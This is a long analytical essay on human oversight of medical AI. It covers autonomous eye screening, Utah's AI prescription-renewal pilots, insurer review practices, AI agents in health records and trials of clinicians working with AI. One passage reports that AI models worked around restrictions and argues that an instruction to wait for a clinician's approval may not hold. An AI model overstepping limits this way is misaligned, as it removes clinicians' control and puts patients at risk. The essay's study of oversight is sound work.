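In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months, and no clinician interprets the photographs. The maker now sells the software as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competing products.

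Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software at ten primary care sites and published the results in 2018. The software flagged about 87% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 91% of those who did not. It therefore cleared roughly one in eight patients who needed a specialist. These misses are less alarming than they would be in a one-time test, because retinopathy usually develops over years and patients who return for screening the next year have another chance to be flagged.

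The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision should see a specialist instead. An all-clear does not rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. The clinic's staff have to apply these limits, so a patient can come to harm even if the software reads every photograph correctly.

The FDA has treated LLMs more cautiously. In December 2025 it cleared an LLM device from UpDoc that works under a clinician's supervision. This could mean that the clinician approves each change in treatment, or that they set a plan in advance and check how the patient is doing. Only the first would involve a clinician in every decision. Either way, a clinician is already responsible for the patient when the software is used.

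### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by waiving its own rules. In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began handling prescription renewals there. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

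A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

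The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, but it can renew about 190 other drugs. These include antidepressants, birth control, a drug for irregular heartbeats, ibuprofen, and anticoagulants, which are dangerous to take with ibuprofen. If a hospital had just started a patient on an anticoagulant, the software could account for it only if it found the prescription through Surescripts or the patient remembered to mention it.

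In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, lists improved health record requirements and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

A second company, Nolla Health, has since gone beyond renewals. Its app issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and it can choose only from treatments the company approved in advance. Both pilots reduce physician review in stages.

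| Physician's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each one before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | A sample each week |

At first, a physician approves each prescription, but later the physician monitors the system instead. By the last stage, most patients' prescriptions never reach a physician, and a monthly check of a 30-day renewal may come after the patient has finished the medication.

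Accounts of the stages in Doctronic's pilot differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stronger test than checking 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, although the agreement requires all of them to be checked.

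Even a flawless first stage could not rule out rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 patients, it could be as high as about 3%.

### What the first results show

During the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

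Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would want more information about 65 of them, and for about 22 of those 65, neither physician would approve the renewal on the information available. Once physicians review renewals after they are issued, all 65 would go straight to the pharmacy unless the company had improved the software by then.

The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but physicians would decide fewer cases.

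These figures are weak evidence of safety. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would probably not have known about it. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, but agreement does not show that the renewals were right, and nobody planted errors to see whether the reviewers would catch them. The state has started an independent evaluation.

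After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had planned to measure most of them later.

### The dispute over who should have been asked

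The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In April, its 11 members recommended suspending the programme immediately. They argued that each refill needs a new assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to end the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer about the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later ones. The American College of Physicians made this distinction in its own letter, acknowledging the current reviews but objecting to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

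*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since described a joint working group with the medical board, and its slides list a wider advisory group that includes clinicians.

Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law is a separate problem. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene over Doctronic. Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether the app is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

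Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. TechTarget also reports that she is concerned the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a patient is injured. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue but does not settle who would be at fault. Utah's programme as a whole has grown quickly, from renewals in January to first prescriptions in the autumn, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

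In August 2026, Doctronic was still in its first stage, in which physicians approved every prescription renewal. The company had permission to bypass that approval but had not yet done so.

### Sorting before anyone looks

Software that does not diagnose or prescribe can also keep a decision from reaching a clinician. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented an example in the journal Science in 2019. A large American hospital used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider the programme. It did not ask doctors about patients who scored lower.

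The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients got lower scores. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could not have fixed the problem by reviewing the names they received fairly, because many of the patients who needed help were not on the list. The researchers later worked with the developer to reduce the bias.

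A false negative, a case that the software wrongly treats as normal, is much harder to recover from than a false alarm. Someone sees a false alarm and can dismiss it, but nobody has a reason to check a case marked as normal, so the hospital may never learn of the mistake unless the patient comes back sicker.

Some AI systems can report a scan as normal without a radiologist reviewing it. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to do this for chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated how it would handle X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays, and would also have wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormal X-rays, though many of the abnormalities they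 missed were probably minor.

On those figures, sending every scan to a busy radiologist would not obviously be safer. But the ten errors, unlike a radiologist's, would be in scans that no human had read. Doctors often look at an X-ray again when a patient fails to improve, and they might be slower to do so if they assume a radiologist has already read it. Each scan's report should therefore state that no human has seen the image. The hospital could also send a random sample of cleared scans to radiologists, since it would otherwise have little chance of finding the errors.

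The FDA is stricter about software that only prioritises scans. Its rule for these devices specifies that they do not remove cases from the reading queue, so a radiologist eventually reads every scan. A delay can still determine what happens to a patient. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan, and the software moves three flagged scans ahead of the next patient's, which shows a brain bleed that the software missed. That patient waits an extra half hour and would have been better off without the software, even though it may help patients on average by getting flagged bleeds read sooner.

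### A signature on a denial

Insurers offer the clearest examples of review in name only. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had checked the treatments against lists of accepted diagnoses and passed the mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches.

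Cigna replied that the software was simple matching, not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients could still be billed for that treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to go ahead.

A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns care that patients were still receiving. The families who sued say the insurer relied on a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients needed in a nursing home or rehabilitation, and stopped paying when that time ran out. UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the insurer had done wrong.

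The families allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. This suggests that the original reviewers missed something that a second reviewer noticed. It does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, because very few patients appealed and those with strong cases were probably more likely to.

A signature on a denial shows who had formal authority and gives regulators and courts a person to question, but it does not prove that the signer opened the record. Timing logs can sometimes prove that the signer did not read it, since nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. A slow signature is weaker evidence that the signer did read it, because a doctor may leave a file open without reading it.

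Under Utah's agreement, the state will not discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a clinician who never considered the case. The arrangement is public, whereas Cigna's patients learned from journalists how their reviews worked.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, aims to ensure that clinicians actually make the decisions they sign. An algorithm may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that determination. The software must also consider the patient's own history, not just group data. Insurers may still automate approvals, which makes sense because a mistaken approval rarely harms the patient. However, the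 law sets no minimum review time, and many employers' health plans fall outside state insurance law.

Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, has similar rules for the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, these insurers have had to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial on medical grounds. The agency that runs Medicare has said that an algorithm can assist with a decision but that a predicted length of stay is not enough to end coverage.

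WISeR, a federal experiment, brings AI into traditional Medicare too. It began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. A licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. The programme checks for improper denials, which should restrain the companies, but requiring a licensed clinician does not address the pressure on clinicians whose employer profits from denials.

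### AI agents in health records

In August 2025 Epic, which supplies records software to many large American hospitals, announced AI assistants for clinicians, patients and billing staff. The clinicians' assistant can draft notes and prepare orders. Whoever signs an order still makes the decision, though the draft may influence them. An agent could bypass the clinician if it can complete the step itself.

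Rules written before AI agents existed still determine much of what needs approval. In hospitals that treat Medicare patients, a practitioner must promptly authenticate each order, but this can happen after staff have acted on it. Hospitals can also use standing orders, in which medical staff approve a protocol in advance. A nurse can then give a flu vaccine, for instance, without asking a doctor about each patient. If a hospital let an agent start orders in the same way, clinicians would have approved the protocol but not its use for each patient. The regulations were written for orders started by staff, so they do not settle whether an agent may start one.

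Prescriptions sent to a pharmacy normally need a licensed prescriber, so Doctronic needed a waiver. Its software, the best-documented clinical agent here, looks up prescription data, questions the patient and can send the renewal. In the first stage, a physician must approve the renewal before the software sends it. The later stages would remove that approval, putting the software at the most independent level of the FDA's proposed risk grid.

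Many actions in a health record need no signature. An agent might close an alert, route a message or book a follow-up in six weeks instead of two. Suppose six years ago an agent had sorted the incoming reports at the clinic of the man with chest pain, and had filed the one about his slightly widened aorta under "no action needed". The agent would not have ordered or prescribed anything, but no doctor would have decided whether he needed another scan. Hospitals should therefore require approval based on how an action could affect the patient, as well as whether it counts as an order.

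Instructing an AI agent to wait for a clinician's approval may not be enough to make it wait. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had worked around restrictions in settings outside clinical care. A hospital would be safer if its records system blocked any order a clinician had not approved.

### When a bypass may be worth it

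The argument for letting AI decide alone where access to care is poor applies to much of Utah. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar case for a separate agreement with the company Legion on psychiatric medicines, estimating that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare.

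There is better evidence that autonomous eye screening improves access. In a trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an autonomous AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group, although a specialist's exam might have been more thorough.

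A second argument is that human review of routine tasks is often slight already. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, software that asks every patient about side effects and interactions could be more careful than the practice it replaces. The software should be compared with what doctors actually do, which may fall well short of the full reassessment the medical board describes. Utah's pilot has not yet made that comparison. A study could do so by having independent physicians judge a mix of human and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

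A routine refill request can involve a dangerous drug. Renewing an allergy tablet and renewing an anticoagulant take the same few clicks, but a mistake with the anticoagulant could kill the patient. The American College of Physicians says a refill request can also be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If software handles the request, whether anyone notices depends on what the patient is asked and how readily the software refers the case to a physician.

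Utah could therefore move to automatic renewals one group of drugs at a time, starting with those for which a mistake does little harm and is soon noticed. Allergy tablets would be a reasonable first group. Anticoagulants could stay with a physician until enough cases had been reviewed to detect rare errors, which would take far more than 250 patients.

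## Whether clinician review improves on AI alone

Leaving anticoagulant renewals to a physician helps patients only if she corrects more of the software's mistakes than she introduces. The same applies to a doctor who checks an AI's diagnoses, since she may overrule correct answers as well as fix wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The joint accuracy of the AI and the reviewer is then:

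*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

The first part counts the correct answers she leaves unchanged, and the second counts the errors she corrects. The AI alone would score *p*, so her review helps only if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects 16% of its errors, which is about the share of invented statements that junior clinicians caught in GPT-4o's output. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 16 of the 100 errors. Her review improves on the AI alone only if she changes fewer than 16 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, or about 1.8%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%, even if she corrects half of its errors.

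Noticing an error is not always enough to correct it. A doctor may rightly doubt the AI's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Her doubt may still help the patient if it leads her to order a scan.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each correction prevented ten times as much harm as each wrong change caused, the reviewer of the 99% accurate AI could wrongly change about 5% of its correct answers before patients were worse off. But a reviewer who fixes minor errors and occasionally dismisses a correct warning of a brain bleed could raise accuracy and still leave patients worse off.

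### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor

A hospital deciding whether to have doctors review an AI's answers needs to know whether the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI needs a looser test, which is whether the two together do no worse than the doctor alone. If a doctor scores 75%, the AI 87% and the two together 82%, the AI has helped the doctor, but the doctor's review has made the results worse than the AI would have achieved alone.

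*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone. This comparison is reasonable if a doctor is going to make the final decision anyway, but it leaves out AI working alone, so it can't show whether a doctor should make that decision.

Many studies can't show whether clinician review improves on AI alone because they don't report how the AI performed by itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 88 about diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those 67 also reported the AI's performance alone. About 86% of the 140 studies had positive results, but these included faster work and user acceptance as well as better decisions. The reviewers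 warn against treating the 86% figure as an estimate of effectiveness.

The JAMA essay relies on a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone. They report that adding a person to a better AI led to losses, meaning that the team did worse than the AI alone. The person may still have done better with the AI than without it. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, so most of the evidence may come from other fields. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues examined 52 studies, all in clinical settings, and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely beat both the clinician and the AI.

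### Trials with written cases

Much of the current argument began with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources. That difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had too little practice writing prompts.

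Goh and colleagues then tested decisions about tests and treatment, where there may be no single right answer. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an article from the hospital where some of the researchers work, describes how 92 physicians worked through five cases. Physicians with the chatbot scored significantly higher than those without it, and about as well as the chatbot alone. Fewer of their answers carried a risk of mild or moderate harm (3.7% against 5.3%), though the risk of severe harm was nearly the same in both groups. They also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, so the chatbot may have helped partly by slowing them down.

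Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the problem in the first trial was how the doctors and the AI worked together. They reused that trial's cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own assessment with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both assessments. Nearly all of the 70 participants were specialists in internal medicine. Some saw the AI's assessment before answering, and the rest saw it afterwards.

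Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who worked with it. This is the best result here for keeping a doctor involved, but it does not show that the doctors added anything. Everett and colleagues based the AI's score on only 30 answers and designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two ways of working, so a loss of a few points from adding the doctor could have gone undetected.

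The trial also gives little support for having doctors answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it after answering. This may be because the AI copied the doctors who answered first. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Doctors who answered first still gained from the AI overall, with their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

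Physicians trained to use an LLM still scored lower than the LLM alone in a trial of 58 physicians by Qazi and colleagues, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Physicians with an LLM did much better than those without one, averaging 71.4% compared with 42.6%, but the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

### When doctors reject good advice

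In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Each participant could list three diagnoses. Participants in the AI group first answered alone, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their list, so the trial can show where accuracy was gained or lost.

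Participants without AI listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Participants with AI did worse than GPT-5 alone because they did not always take its correct advice. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

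That leaves 93 correct suggestions that did not lead to a correct answer. Even if GPT-5 was right in all 69 cases that participants got right at first, it made at most 247 correct suggestions, so at least 38% of them did not lead to a correct answer. When an AI is right 77.1% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error will still do worse than the AI alone if they change more than about 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones. These participants therefore could not have improved on GPT-5, even if they had caught all its mistakes.

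The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they were solving the cases themselves and had already committed to a diagnosis. They hadn't been asked to review GPT-5's answers. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer and looks for reasons to reject it might accept more of its correct answers, but also more of its wrong ones, as happened in the experiments with seeded errors. The group without AI also had no other reference sources, which probably made the AI's benefit look larger.

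| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first three trials in the table graded the quality of the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those from the last trial.

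Doctors reject good advice more often in some cases than in others. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about his team's study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, but the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight to benefit on average. Combining the AI with a radiologist worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was unsure, its advice made the radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar therefore suggests that the AI read the scans it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

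Some studies have more favorable results for clinicians. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* (Lam et al., 2025) found that input from physicians improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases. The physicians may have noticed something the models missed, or known which of several plausible answers to rule out.

AI does not always help clinicians either. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which Prof. Valmed, an LLM certified in the EU, did not make doctors' diagnoses of rheumatic disease more accurate, though they needed less time per case. By contrast, in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians' accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3%, and mid-level physicians'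 from 42.2% to 68.8%. Some of that improvement may come from having a second look at the same cases.

### What the pooled results add

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis by Feuerriegel, covers 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with an LLM were more accurate than those without one by a fifth of a standard deviation. This is a small improvement, which would move an average physician from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

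Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone. The evidence was limited to ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Only two could be combined on diagnostic accuracy, and the confidence interval was so wide that the result is almost uninformative. Two others showed a gain of 4.9 points on combined scores for diagnosis and management, but the researchers would expect the result in a new setting to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41.

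A third meta-analysis, by Chen and colleagues (2026), also compared clinicians with and without LLMs. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, conclude from this meta-analysis and Wang's that assisted clinicians do better on average for several kinds of diagnosis, but that the risk of bias is substantial. Studies that find a benefit may also be more likely to get published. The pooled evidence therefore suggests that AI helps by the looser baseline, though how much is quite uncertain. It gives little reason to think that clinicians usually meet the stricter baseline.

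### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests in real care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. With Penda's AI Consult, the clinician decides and an LLM checks for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. The tool runs in the background while the clinician fills in the record, and it shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but does not have to follow it.

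*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so the reviewers may have found fewer errors partly because the notes were better.

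Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran the randomised trial that Ranji cites, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

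Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate showed fewer failures with AI, but neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant. The researchers' plausible range for the effect of AI ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a modest one is still possible.

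Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the LLM's cost of four cents. No serious harm was linked to the tool, but the researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms or to establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

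The trial also shows the same pattern as the kidney cases. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of these responses were not clinically justified, and at least 634 of those must have been responses to advice it had rated favorably. Clinicians may sometimes have had good reasons that they did not write down, but that is unlikely to explain most of these responses.

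Getting clinicians to look at the advice is also a problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used an earlier version of the tool, which required them to click a button for advice, in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. Advice cannot improve a decision if the clinician never sees it, and a trial that shows the AI's answer to every doctor will not reveal how often that happens.

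Neither Kenyan study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so their results apply only to the looser baseline. The 918 sound alerts don't show that Penda could do without its clinicians, because the AI relied on what they had typed, which depended on their questions and examinations. The panel also reviewed only cases in which the AI had raised a serious concern, so its ratings don't show how often the AI missed one.

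### Supervising an AI that talks to patients

An AI that questions the patient itself depends less on a clinician's notes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 online visits in which the AI's recommendations were better than those of doctors who could see the AI's advice. This is the closest evidence here on how well doctors supervise such a system in real care. If the doctors read the advice before deciding, they made it worse on balance, but if many never opened it, the study mostly compared two separate opinions and is much weaker evidence about supervision.

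The study also compared recommendations, which may differ from what happened to the patients afterwards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a research programme on an "AI co-clinician" meant to work directly with patients under a physician's supervision, according to Dose of AI's *The Proof Problem* (2026). Measuring patients' health after those encounters would be more informative than collecting more ratings, particularly if the researchers also recorded what the AI would have done without the physician.

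### Why written cases and practice disagree

In written cases, AI often improves doctors' scores a lot and scores even higher on its own. In the Kenyan clinics, it improved the notes without a clear effect on patients' health. One reason is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. When treatment fails for only 2% of patients, even a useful tool can prevent few failures.

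The other part is the selection of facts that Wachter objected to. A clinician has usually chosen the facts before a written case reaches the AI, so the score for "AI alone" partly reflects that clinician's skill. Adam Rodman, who worked on several of these trials, told Narang that LLMs are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources" (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). He thinks they are poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient or calling someone who knows more.

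Brodeur and colleagues, in Science in April 2026, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the unedited records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Two physicians, rating blind, scored the model as high as attending physicians or higher at all three stages from arrival to admission. Its lead was widest at arrival, when the least information was available. This is good evidence that the AI's accuracy does not depend only on tidy test cases, although staff still had to collect the information in the records. The study did not test doctors and the AI together, so it cannot show whether review would have helped.

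Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, in which the LLM beat the clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons. It won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Simulations can test AI under some realistic conditions before patients are involved. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had to get the facts by questioning a simulated patient aloud. The simulator answered only the questions they asked, so they could miss a fact that a written case would have included.

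Goh's and Everett's trials used GPT-4, the Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and the kidney trial used GPT-5, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Today's models would probably score higher alone, which makes the stricter baseline harder for a reviewer to meet. A better model might also improve the Kenyan result on treatment failure, but perhaps not by much. More than nine in ten of the red alerts that the panel reviewed already contained sound advice, and a newer model would not by itself make clinicians follow it.

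## How to test whether a clinician's judgement still decides

To have effective control, a clinician has to form a view that doesn't just copy the AI's, and that view has to be able to change what happens to the patient. A hospital can't learn from trials that compare doctors with AI whether its own doctors still decide anything.

The second condition is fairly easy to test. Testers can create a fictional patient in a copy of the records system, have a doctor reject the AI's drafted order, and check whether the order stops. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that people also need to be able to pause an AI agent, revoke its access and restore a safe state, and a hospital can rehearse those steps too. The paper adds that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. A doctor who approves "start anticoagulant" without seeing the dose has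 no control over the dose.

It is much harder to find out whether she formed a view of her own, because careful and careless agreement leave the same record.

### What signatures and override rates leave open

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Oversight can be fictional in this sense even when the reviewer signs off on decisions and has an override button.

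Override rates record what doctors do, but on their own they don't show how well doctors review an AI's recommendations. Suppose doctors override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, it makes 20 errors, and the doctors could have overridden exactly those, which would be excellent review. If the AI is right only 85% of the time, it makes 150 errors, and the same 20 overrides leave at least 130 wrong recommendations in place. Doctors who approve nearly everything unread could easily produce that result.

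A higher rate would not settle the matter either, since doctors can reject good advice, as the Kenyan clinicians often did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend and reviews of individual cases.

The recommendations that doctors accepted are more informative. In the example, an independent doctor who checked 100 accepted recommendations would expect to find no errors in the first hospital and about 13 in the second. When errors are rarer, 100 cases are too few, as in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing this kind of audit and requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree. Written reasons are easy to fake, though, especially if an LLM drafts them.

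The auditor should not know what the AI recommended, or she may make the same mistake as the first doctor. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI judges, which are models that grade another AI's output. In their invented example, a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, passing five unsafe notes and rejecting five safe ones. The judge has caught 45 unsafe notes if 50 of the 100 are unsafe, but none if only five are. Agreement is 90% in both cases, and the same arithmetic applies to a doctor.

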